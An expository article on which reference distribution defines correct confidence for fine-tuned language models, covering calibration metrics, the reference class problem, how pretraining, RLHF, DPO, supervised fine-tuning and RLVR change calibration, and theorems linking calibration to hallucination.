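# Which reference distribution defines correct confidence for a fine-tuned model

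## What calibration means and why it always names a distribution

Calibration is the agreement between a predictor's confidence and how often it is right. The idea comes from statistics, where weather forecasting is the stock example. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Researchers now apply the idea to language models because people and programs use a model's confidence to decide whether to act on an answer or check it first.

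A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far, and it generates an answer by sampling one token at a time. It is therefore a policy, a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over answers. Pretraining produces the base model by raising the probability of each token that actually came next in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains the base model further. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the pretraining objective but uses a smaller set of prompts with good answers written by people or another model. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own answers, a scorer rates them, and training shifts probability towards the high-scoring ones. The scorer may be a second model that imitates human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or an automatic check of the final answer (reinforcement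 learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR).

### The definition and a worked example

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by the condition

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. They add that the probability is "over the joint distribution" of inputs and labels. Most of their experiments used image classifiers, for which this needed little comment because the task came with a test set and they could assume that training, validation and test data all came from one distribution. A language model has no default distribution, because its inputs are whatever people type and the labels depend on the answers it writes. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) studies when language models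 are calibrated about the meaning of their answers, and says that its own version of the definition "depends crucially on the distribution".

Suppose a model gives confidence 0.8 to every question, and answers 90% of geography questions and 60% of law questions correctly. Whether it is calibrated on an exam depends on the mix of geography and law questions.

| Exam | Share of geography | Right on geography | Right on law | Right overall | Confidence |
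|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly geography | 2/3 | 90% | 60% | 80% | 0.8 |
| Mostly law | 1/3 | 90% | 60% | 70% | 0.8 |
| Mostly law, after fine-tuning | 1/3 | 90% | 75% | 80% | 0.8 |

The model is calibrated on the mostly-geography exam overall, although it is ten points underconfident on the geography questions and twenty points overconfident on the law questions. The same model is overconfident by ten points on the mostly-law exam, because only the mix of questions has changed. If fine-tuning then raises its accuracy on law to 75%, it becomes calibrated on that exam without any change in its confidence.

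The example also shows that calibration, which is a property of a population of answers, is a weak requirement. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model that always gives 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, though its confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### How researchers measure it

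The usual measures need two things for each question: a confidence and a label that marks the answer correct or incorrect.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts n answers into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin B_m, and averages the gaps with weights equal to the bins' shares of the answers:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|.

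In the example, all answers fall in one bin, so ECE is 0 on the mostly-geography exam and 0.1 on the mostly-law exam. ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and it varies with the choice of bins. A model can also bring it close to zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as the example's model happens to do on the first exam.

The Brier score is the mean of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is harder to satisfy than ECE. On the mostly-geography exam, the constant 0.8 scores 0.16, while a second model with the same accuracy that gives 0.9 on geography and 0.6 on law scores a better 0.14, although both have an ECE of zero. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is best when the stated probability equals the true one. The log loss, which pretraining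 minimises, is also a proper scoring rule. Guo and colleagues note that it is lowest in expectation only when the model recovers the true conditional distribution of the data. The same property holds for supervised fine-tuning, but the distribution is that of the fine-tuning data. It does not hold for reward alone, because if one answer to a prompt earns more than the others, the expected reward is highest when the policy gives that answer every time.

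AUROC measures ranking: it is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. The model that always reports 0.8 scores 0.5, the same as random ranking, and the model that separates the two subjects scores 0.71. Halving every confidence would ruin calibration but leave both scores unchanged, so a good AUROC is no evidence that a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

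When confidence and accuracy disagree, the common fix is a calibration map, a function fitted on labelled data that turns raw confidence into a probability of being correct. The simplest is temperature scaling, which divides the model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes probabilities, by one constant. On questions with two options, a constant of about 1.64 turns a confidence of 0.8 into 0.7, which corrects the model's confidence on the mostly-law exam but would leave it ten points underconfident on the mostly-geography one.

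Measuring calibration takes little extra work, since most benchmarks already supply the labels. Yet Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though those reports gave results on dozens of benchmarks. They present this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. The exception they name is OpenAI's older report on GPT-4.

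### Four choices inside the probability

To compute P(correct | confidence = p), we have to choose which questions to ask, which policy answers them, which rule marks an answer correct, and which number to read as the confidence, called the confidence signal. The questions, answers and labels make up the reference distribution, which is the distribution over which we claim the model is calibrated. Recent experiments have varied each of the four choices while holding much of the rest fixed, and each choice can change whether a model counts as calibrated.

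The choice of questions can turn measured overconfidence into underconfidence. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Overall, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. But they were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law-school admission test and, with one exception, underconfident on science trivia and on reading passages from the SAT. One of the six sets isolates difficulty. It asks a model to guess a person's age at death, given their sex and an age they had already reached, and to state the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Actuarial tables supply the true probability. The models gave a probability of 34.2% for being within one year, when the true figure was 9.6%, and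 80.5% for being within twenty years, when it was 92.0%. The researchers favour the explanation that difficulty affects accuracy more than it affects confidence, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect when they observe it in people. The overall nine points of overconfidence therefore partly reflect how hard the questions were.

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) gives the same kind of result model by model. The gap between confidence and accuracy for the Claude model in that study was −0.025 on standard tasks, which is close to perfect, and +0.196 on hard ones. The GPT model's gap rose from 0.108 to 0.372. Pooling the questions still requires choosing a reference distribution. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) weights every domain equally, arguing that easy domains would dominate a pooled average and mask poor calibration in hard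 ones. Equal weighting is sensible for a safety audit, but it is also a reference distribution, and it may not match any user's mix of questions.

It matters which policy writes the answers, because a model can also assign confidence to answers it did not write. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, studied five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets. They had each model answer the same questions under two different prompts and computed the probability that the model assigned to each answer. After the question alone, the two answers scored almost the same, with an average difference of 0.008. After the prompt that had produced one of them, that answer scored 0.187 higher. The models' stated confidence also did little to separate correct from incorrect outside answers. It was only 0.056 higher for a correct reference answer than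 for a plausible wrong answer from another model. Kim and Kang conclude that a confidence threshold set on a model's own answers does not carry over to answers from another source. A policy also depends on the prompt as well as the weights. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were reliably calibrated when the prompt asked for a word or a sentence, but not when it asked for step-by-step reasoning first. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it changes the policy for every prompt.

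Measured calibration depends on the rule used to mark answers. Kim and Kang replaced a lenient rule, which only requires one string to contain the other, with exact match. Accuracy fell by 0.106 on average, and every calibration error measured against it had to change. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, compared eight ways of computing confidence under seven grading functions and found that changing the grader alone changed which method ranked best. They trace part of the effect to length. The probability of a whole answer falls as the answer grows, and graders that count overlapping words also favour short answers, so confidence and grade agree for a reason unrelated to truth. Grading errors that are correlated with confidence in this way favour particular methods, whereas random errors would only pull AUROC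 towards 0.5.

In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 91% used an automatic judge to mark answers, and that only 23% of those had compared the judge with human markers. In their experiments, the confidence method that ranked first of seven against human labels often fell to between fourth and sixth under a poor judge. Marking also requires a rule for which strings count as the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues make this rule explicit with a function that sorts strings into classes of equivalent answers, and they note that a model might be calibrated under one such function and miscalibrated under another.

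Researchers use several signals of confidence, namely token probabilities, a percentage that the model states, agreement among several sampled answers, and the output of a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the last three and concluded that they do not behave as interchangeable measures of one quantity. Agreement among samples had the best Brier score but took about ten times as much compute. Even a single signal can vary widely with the prompt. Kim and Kang kept the answers and labels fixed and found an average token probability of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had asked for a guess and a probability. The models were underconfident in 18 of 20 settings by the first measure and overconfident in all 20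 by the second. Chatbot users see only the text, so the stated percentage is the signal that matters to them, though whether it is sincere is a separate question from whether it is calibrated.

### When calibration survives a change of questions

Some predictors in the geography and law example would have stayed calibrated when the exam changed. Let r(x) be the probability that the policy answers question x correctly, and c(x) its confidence. Calibration over a distribution D requires that, for every p, the average of r(x) − c(x) under D is zero among questions with c(x) = p. If c(x) = r(x) for every question, this average is zero whatever weights D puts on the questions. The model that gives 0.9 on geography and 0.6 on law has confidence equal to its average accuracy in each subject, so changing the mix of subjects alone cannot make it miscalibrated.

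If the two functions differ, the predictor is calibrated only when its errors cancel, and whether they cancel depends on the weights. For the constant 0.8 on the mostly-geography exam, the sum is 2/3 × (+0.1) + 1/3 × (−0.2) = 0. On the mostly-law exam, it is 1/3 × (+0.1) + 2/3 × (−0.2) = −0.1. This kind of change is called covariate shift: the frequency of inputs changes, but the probability of each outcome given the input stays the same. A predictor that gives the true probability for every input stays calibrated under covariate shift, but one that is calibrated only on average can lose calibration unless someone corrects for the new mixture, for instance by reweighting the labelled data.

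This immunity covers changes in the questions but not changes in r(x) itself, which fine-tuning can cause. After fine-tuning lifts accuracy on law to 75%, the model that reports 0.9 or 0.6 depending on the subject is fifteen points underconfident on law. Its ECE on the mostly-law exam is 0.1, while the model that reports 0.8 for every subject is calibrated on that exam.

The "true probability" r(x) that a model answers a single input correctly depends on how the policy chooses its answers. If it samples them, one can estimate r(x) by asking the same question a thousand times and counting the correct answers. If it always takes the most probable token, it gives the same answer every time, so r(x) is either 1 or 0. In that case, staying calibrated under every possible change of questions requires knowing exactly which answers are right. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it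 means*, makes the corresponding point about risk scores for people. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group, because the cases an imperfect predictor gets wrong can be gathered into a group where its scores are not calibrated.

### The reference class problem

Anyone who wants something between calibration on average and perfection must therefore say which groups count. Philosophers of probability have long known this difficulty as the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek says it arises when an event can be classified in several ways and its probability changes with the classification. Most philosophers had treated it as a defect of frequentism, the view that probabilities are relative frequencies, but Hájek argues that versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations face it too.

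*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) describes a student, Karl, who is about to sit a statistics exam. We could estimate his risk of failing from the share of his other exams that he has failed, or from the share of other students who fail statistics. Both estimates are reasonable, but they will usually differ, and neither uses everything there is to know about Karl and the exam. The same problem arises in the exam with two subjects. A question about where a maritime boundary runs under a treaty belongs to both geography, where the model is right 90% of the time, and law, where it is right 60% of the time. Without data on questions that belong to both subjects, there is no reason to prefer one frequency over the other.

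Dawid also orders calibration conditions by strength. The weakest requires the average forecast to match the overall frequency. The familiar one requires a match at each forecast value. A forecaster who always says 50% in a place where it rains every other day meets both, but fails when the odd-numbered days are checked alone. The strongest condition requires a match on every subset that can be picked out using the forecaster's information. Two forecasters who use the same information and both satisfy this condition must, in the long run, converge on the same forecasts. That is as close as the theory comes to a correct individual probability, and it depends on the information used. Someone with richer data would have different valid forecasts, but these would still average 40% over the cases where the less informed forecaster says 40%. No method guarantees such forecasts for every possible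 future. In the example, 0.8 is right for someone who cannot see the subject of a question and knows that two thirds are geography, while 0.9 and 0.6 are right for someone who can see it.

Hu concludes that calibration within one group does not settle what a score means for an individual who belongs to many groups. A lawyer may see "0.8" beside a model's answer and have read a report that the model is calibrated, yet the answers the lawyer gets with that score will be correct only six times in ten.

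Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, treats every probability as the output of a prediction method, which includes a choice of what to ignore. The paper defines calibration on a stated, finite set of events as requiring that the predictions add up to the number of events that occur. On a mostly-law exam of 300 questions, a constant confidence of 0.8 predicts 240 correct answers, but there are 210, so it is not calibrated on that exam. Höltgen then proves that if predictions are calibrated on each set of events with equal stakes, a decision-maker can use them to forecast the total payoff correctly. This is a reason to prefer reference classes that match the decisions someone will take. For a fine-tuned model, however, those decisions are in the future, while the labelled evidence comes from earlier questions and often from an earlier policy.

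### The candidate standards

For a fine-tuned model there are at least five things that one could mean by correct confidence:

- The training text. Confidence is right when it matches how often text of the kind the model was trained on continues in that way. By this standard a widespread legal myth deserves a high probability.
- The base model. Confidence is right when it agrees with what the model gave before fine-tuning, on the assumption that pretraining left it calibrated and later training disturbed it.
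- A labelled calibration set. Confidence is right when it matches accuracy on a fixed collection of graded answers. In the example such a set yields 0.8 or 0.7 depending on its share of geography, and it records the answers of whichever policy was current when the marking took place.
- The policy's own answers to the questions it meets in use. After fine-tuning this gives 0.75 for law. Labels are hardest to come by here, because people seldom put a question to a model when they already hold the answer.
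- A family of groups at once. Confidence is right when it matches accuracy within geography, within law, and within every other group on a list, a demand that computer scientists call multicalibration. Someone still has to draw up the list.

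## How fine-tuning changed the calibration of pretrained models

The belief that pretraining leaves a model calibrated, and that later training disturbs it, goes back to two early measurements. In March 2023 OpenAI published two plots of GPT-4's calibration on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. The plots measured confidence as the probability the model gave to each of the letters A to D. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 on the same questions after post-training, the fine-tuning stages that turn a base model into an assistant. OpenAI reported the loss of calibration but did not explain it.

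Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic had made a similar comparison the year before, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Their larger base models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, as long as the prompt labelled the options with letters and asked for a letter. When the researchers replaced the last option on MMLU questions with "none of the above", accuracy fell and calibration on that option became much worse.

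Kadavath and colleagues also looked briefly at an RLHF policy, which they had trained from the same base models to be helpful and harmless. It appeared badly miscalibrated, but dividing its logits by a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations. They cautioned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature cannot fix.

If one constant corrects calibration on three evaluations, RLHF mostly exaggerated probability differences already present in the base model. Whether this is true of other fine-tuned models depends on what their training rewarded and why the base model was calibrated.

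### Why minimising log loss tends to calibrate a model

Nakkiran and colleagues offer a theory of the base model's calibration that also covers open-ended questions. They sample many answers to a question, group those that mean the same thing, and use the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence. They count the prediction as correct if that group's answer matches the reference answer.

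They prove that, for any distribution D, a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense on D if and only if no simple reweighting of a certain kind would lower its log loss on D. Such a reweighting multiplies the probability of every answer in the largest group by a factor that depends only on the confidence, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one.

A short calculation shows why. Take all the questions on which the model has confidence c, and let a be the fraction on which the largest group is correct. If the factor is e^τ, the average log loss on these questions changes by

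log(1 − c + c·e^τ) − a·τ.

The slope of this expression at τ = 0 is c − a, and the expression is convex, so leaving the model unchanged is optimal exactly when a = c. Training can therefore always reduce the log loss of a miscalibrated model. For example, if the model is 70% confident and 60% correct, the best factor is about 0.64, which brings the confidence down to 60% and lowers the loss by about 0.02 per question.

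The equivalence is a theorem, but applying it to real models is partly conjecture. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the network to learn, and they have only partial theoretical support for this. The reweighting must also be easy to carry out one token at a time. To make "Paris" answers less likely as a group, the model has to adjust its probabilities from the first token onwards, before the phrasing is determined. This requires an estimate of how likely the model is to produce such an answer, but not of whether Paris is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if these estimates are available inside the network, a small additional circuit can do the reweighting.

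The theorem requires the loss and the calibration to refer to the same distribution, but models are not pretrained on a trivia benchmark alone. The researchers suppose that pretraining text is varied enough for the model to behave as if it had trained on each benchmark. They also sketch a more formal version, in which the pretraining data are a mixture. If the model can easily tell which part of the mixture a question comes from, the same argument implies that it is calibrated on each part separately. This would be multicalibration over the kinds of question the model can recognise. It does not guarantee calibration on questions or prompt formats that are foreign to the training text.

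Supervised fine-tuning minimises the same loss, so the argument also applies there, with the fine-tuning data as D. The argument does not apply to training that maximises a reward, so the theory does not determine whether the resulting policy will be calibrated.

### Tests on base and fine-tuned models

To test the theory, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. For each question they sampled 50 answers at temperature 1.

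Even base models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated on short and full-sentence answers. Across the base models, accuracy did not correlate with calibration error, so a weak model can be as well calibrated as a strong one. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident.

Different companies' assistants differ in many ways besides the training objective, so the more informative test compares three models with a common origin: the base model Mistral-7B, a version of it after supervised fine-tuning, and that version after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated and the other two were better calibrated, as the theory would suggest. However, this is only one lineage, and the DPO stage changed the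 training data as well as the objective.

The theory may also explain why base models lose their calibration under chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before answering. On a hard mathematics problem, a model usually cannot predict its final answer before working through the problem, so it lacks the estimate that the reweighting requires. To test this, the researchers trained small adapters on Qwen2.5 base models to output the distribution of final answers directly from a GSM8K question. Where the adapter came close to the true distribution, the underlying model tended to be well calibrated. The adapter did badly only in the chain-of-thought cases and with the smallest model when it answered in sentences.

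Base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on the mathematics sets. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 sampled answers was almost always correct but made up well under 100% of the samples. Suppose it makes up 70% of the samples on every question and is always correct. Then 0.7 is far too low a confidence for a system that takes a majority vote, but it is exactly the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. The two cases differ only in the rule for choosing an answer. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

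### When one temperature can undo the change

The theory explains why reward maximisation may lose calibration, but not why dividing by 2.5 should bring it back. For that we need the form of the policy that RLHF aims at. RLHF usually maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the policy in training, π₀ is the policy it started from, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The constant β sets the weight of the penalty. For simplicity, take π₀ to be the base model, although in practice it has usually had supervised fine-tuning already. The best policy is

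π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. To see this, substitute log π* into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*) for each prompt. The first part does not depend on π, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*.

Training thus multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. A temperature does something more restricted. Dividing the logits by T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales. One temperature can turn π* back into π₀ on every question only if π* is proportional to π₀ raised to some fixed power α, and this requires

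r(x, y) = β(α − 1) · log π₀(y | x) + b(x),

where b(x) may vary with the prompt but not with the answer. In words, the reward must be a linear function of the log-probability that the base model already gave the answer. The right temperature is then T = α. With α = 2.5, a two-option question on which the base model gave 0.7 comes out of training at 0.89, and a temperature of 2.5 returns it to 0.7.

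Human preferences don't guarantee such a reward. For example, the slope can differ between subjects. If training sharpens geography answers with α = 2.5 and law answers with α = 1.5, a compromise temperature of 2 turns a base probability of 0.7 into 0.74 on geography and 0.65 on law. Some temperature could still make the model calibrated on average over a given mix of the two, but the errors would cancel only for that mix.

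The failure is worse when the reward depends on something unrelated to the base probability. Suppose a plain answer has a base probability of 0.7, an assured-sounding alternative has 0.3, and the assured tone adds 2β to the reward. Training then raises the probability of the assured answer to 0.76. A temperature of 2.5 lowers this to 0.61, but no temperature can lower it below one half, because dividing logits by a positive number never changes their order. If the reward has moved the policy to different answers, we need labels to find out how often the new ones are right.

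Researchers could check this condition. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same relation in reverse, treating β · log(π/π₀) as the reward implicit in a fine-tuned model. Plotting this quantity against log π₀ for the options of many questions would show whether the points fall on parallel lines. This check is also more relevant than one based on the reward model's own scores, because people mostly use RLHF on conversations, and its effect on exam questions depends on how that training generalises.

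Kadavath and colleagues' single constant suggests that the points would have been roughly in line for their policy, at least on those three evaluations. It is weaker evidence about longer answers, since an answer chosen from lettered options is only one token. Over many tokens, dividing the logits at each step is not equivalent to raising the probability of the whole answer to a power, because each step is rescaled separately. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a different repair, which uses the base model to correct the fine-tuned one.

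### Preference collapse and data the model already knew

The formula for π* also shows how preference training can turn moderate preferences into extreme confidence. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the starting policy gives the two equal probability. A reward model trained in the standard way learns to score A about 0.85 higher than B, which is the log-odds of that preference. π* would then choose A over B 70% of the time with β = 1, and 99.98% of the time with β = 0.1.

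Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, propose that this effect, which earlier work had named preference collapse, generalises from pairs of answers to exam questions. The aligned model puts nearly all its probability on one of the letters A to D whether or not that letter is correct. Their remedy is further supervised training on labelled questions from the domain of interest. In their experiments, it cut the ECE of preference-trained models from 14.2–20.1% to 2.4–6.5%. This result does not confirm that preference collapse caused the overconfidence, because training on correct labels with log loss would tend to reduce overconfidence from any source. The training also gives the model a new reference distribution, that of the labelled domain questions, rather than returning it to the base model's.

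Further training of this kind can raise a model's accuracy to a level where, Xiao and colleagues argue, some calibration error is unavoidable. They define a target model as the most accurate one achievable with zero ECE. A model less accurate than the target can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, and they find that preference-trained models are typically in this group. Models more accurate than the target cannot reach zero ECE at their current accuracy. They bound the error attainable at a given accuracy by twice the distance from the target's accuracy. If the target's accuracy is 60%, for example, the bound is 20 points for models at either 50% or 70%, but only the model at 50% can reach zero.

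The threshold is better understood as a limit on what a given network learns when its own probabilities have to be both accurate and calibrated. It is doubtful that the upper regime is a limit on calibration itself, because a calibration map could give any model with better than chance accuracy an ECE of zero for its chosen answers by reporting the model's overall accuracy every time. The threshold still seems right as a practical warning, because the researchers found that fine-tuning heavily for accuracy worsened calibration, and they had to add a penalty that pulls the confidence in each bin towards its accuracy.

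Supervised fine-tuning can thus cause overconfidence too. This is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem concerns loss on a distribution, whereas training lowers the loss on particular examples. Nakkiran and colleagues make this point about image classifiers, which are often overconfident because practitioners keep training them for accuracy after the loss on held-out data has begun to rise.

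Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* that fine-tuning on examples that match what the model already knows causes overconfidence, while examples that contain new knowledge improve calibration. The overconfidence likely arises because the model already answers familiar examples correctly, so training can lower the loss only by raising the probability of those answers, which increases confidence without improving accuracy. Real fine-tuning sets almost always overlap with pretraining knowledge, so the researchers treat known and new examples differently during training. They report that this reduced ECE by an average of 57% for Llama3-8B compared with standard fine-tuning, and that calibration also improved on tasks outside the training domain.

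### Supervised fine-tuning and RLVR on the same tasks

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They trained three Qwen3 models on 500 commonsense questions and, separately, on 500 content moderation examples. They tested each model on the dataset it was trained on and on a second dataset for the same task. They measured confidence as the probability of the token that states the decision. The table gives their results for the smallest model (1.7 billion parameters) as accuracy / ECE in percentage points.

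| Test set | Before training | Supervised | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (used in training) | 67.5 / 29.9 | 68.6 / 7.4 | 73.7 / 24.4 |
| OpenBookQA (new) | 78.8 / 19.0 | 79.2 / 4.6 | 86.2 / 11.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation (used in training) | 82.2 / 16.2 | 83.7 / 3.5 | 87.8 / 12.2 |
| XSTest (new) | 74.9 / 23.0 | 76.0 / 11.9 | 79.8 / 20.2 |

RLVR lowered ECE on every test set, almost entirely by raising accuracy. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. In the table, that sum is 97 to 98% before training and 98 to 100% after RLVR, so the model was almost certain of its answers both times. An overconfident model can also look well calibrated on easy questions, because its accuracy is close to its high confidence. The largest RLVR model had an ECE of only 4.9 on OpenBookQA, close to the supervised model's 4.3, because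 it answered 94% of the questions correctly.

On new datasets, supervised fine-tuning cut the starting models' calibration error by more than half in four of six comparisons, by 48% in another and by 41% in the remaining one. After fine-tuning, all three model sizes had lower ECE on OpenBookQA than on the commonsense set used in training, but higher ECE on XSTest than on the moderation set. XSTest consists of prompts meant to expose exaggerated caution, so a model can be systematically wrong there in a way that its training data would not reveal.

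The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective, because the supervised models answered immediately while the RLVR models reasoned first, and chain-of-thought alone can disrupt calibration. The starting models also differed from the base models in the earlier tests, since they already produced reasoning and gave nearly every answer a probability close to 1.

To find the source of that near-certainty, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the starting models. The decision token had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to almost 100% of the responses. When they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another example that supported a different answer, the decision changed in at least 92% of cases, and its probability was again close to 1. The decision token therefore matches the conclusion of the reasoning, and its probability measures how clearly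 the reasoning points to that conclusion. Measuring doubt about the reasoning itself would require another method, such as sampling several chains of reasoning and comparing their conclusions.

The researchers conclude that RLVR cannot restore calibration because there are no calibrated responses for it to reinforce. A simpler explanation may be that the reward is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the probability of the decision token, so it would not favour calibrated responses even if there were some.

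Their own method trains the decision token separately, towards certainty when the decision is correct and towards equal probabilities for all options when it is wrong. For the smallest model, this cut ECE on CommonsenseQA from 24.4 to 16.0 with no loss of accuracy. But the targets are biased towards overconfidence. If a model is right with probability a and there are K options, the average target for its chosen option is a + (1 − a)/K. With two options and 88% accuracy, this is 94%, so a model that fitted the targets perfectly would still be six points overconfident. A reward based on the Brier score would not have this bias.

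### Stated confidence after preference training

If preference training damages token probabilities, asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage might work better. Katherine Tian, Eric Mitchell and colleagues reported evidence for this in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023). They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude on TriviaQA, SciQ (science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The stated confidences were typically better calibrated than the models' conditional probabilities, often with about half the ECE. The models' developers did not then offer token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them from repeated samples. These estimates capture much the same signal that works well in base models and that RLHF can damage.

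Later work suggests that fine-tuning may also harm the calibration of stated confidence. Leng and colleagues attached a high or low confidence score, chosen at random, to otherwise identical answers and examined how reward models responded. One reward model preferred the high-confidence version of a good answer 2,884 times and the low-confidence version 89 times. For bad answers, the counts were 2,598 and 374. Without confidence scores, it preferred the good answer to the bad one in 92% of pairs. This fell to 41% when the good answer had low confidence and the bad one had high confidence. A DPO model, which can serve as an implicit reward model, had a milder version of the same bias.

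It is less clear whether the bias makes the trained policy worse. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF degraded calibration compared with supervised fine-tuning, but their results are mixed. For Llama3-8B, RLHF lowered the ECE of stated confidence in 9 of 12 comparisons. For Mistral-7B, it raised ECE in 8 of 12, by less than two points each time. Gains in accuracy explain much of Llama's improvement. On GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, for example, its accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. Its implied average confidence rose only from about 98% to above 99%.

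To test the reward model's influence more directly, the researchers added requests for a confidence score to some of the training prompts. They then trained one policy with the ordinary reward model and another with a version corrected to prefer low confidence on bad answers. The corrected version gave a lower ECE in all 24 comparisons across the two model families. With the ordinary reward model, the AUROC of Llama's stated confidence on direct answers fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, so it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The reward model's bias therefore does harm when the responses used in training include stated confidences.

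The corrected reward model did not always make confidence informative. Mistral's ECE on SciQ fell to 0.011 for direct answers, but the AUROC was 0.51. The policy had come close to stating its average accuracy as its confidence on every question.

The 2023 result from Tian and colleagues has held up only as a comparison between stated confidence and sampled probabilities on particular models and questions. In the study by Leng and colleagues, a supervised Llama model that had not yet undergone RLHF stated about 98% confidence on GSM8K but got only 12% of the questions right when it had to answer directly. Larger and newer models do better, but the eleven that Michael and colleagues tested were still overconfident overall. The ranking of the signals also varies. Agreement among samples had the best Brier score in the 2026 comparison with stated confidence and probes, whereas Tian and colleagues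 had found sampled probabilities to be a worse guide than stated confidence. The studies used different models, questions and measures, so an advantage for stated confidence has to be established again for each fine-tuned model and set of questions.

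## The training text as the standard, and why a calibrated model can still state falsehoods

When the training text is the standard, minimising log loss pushes a base model towards correct confidence. But a model that meets this standard will still generate some falsehoods, even if every sentence in its training text was true.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, were the first to state this as a theorem. They consider arbitrary facts, which a reader could not work out from any rule, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. They assume that the training documents are independent samples from one distribution, that each contains at most one such fact, and that none contains an error. They call a model calibrated, regardless of whether what it generates is true, if the pieces of information it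 generates with probability about z appear, on average, in about a fraction z of natural text.

The proof uses an estimate from Alan Turing. In a large sample, the fraction of items that occur exactly once is close to the probability that the next item will be new. So if half of the training documents state a fact that no other document states, about half of the facts in further text will be new. A calibrated model must therefore assign about half of its probability to unseen statements, but the training text doesn't show which of these are true. Since false statements vastly outnumber true ones, nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods, called hallucinations. Their rate is at least the fraction of facts seen once, minus the model's miscalibration, minus two terms that are small when the training set is large and the possible falsehoods are numerous.

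The bound does not explain errors on facts that appear many times in the training text. Models were notorious for inventing book and article titles, even though real titles usually appear many times. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

### From generating text to classifying it

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to other kinds of error, to prompts, and to training text that includes "I don't know". It shows that any language model can also be used to classify statements as valid or erroneous. If the model makes many mistakes in classifying them, it must also generate many errors.

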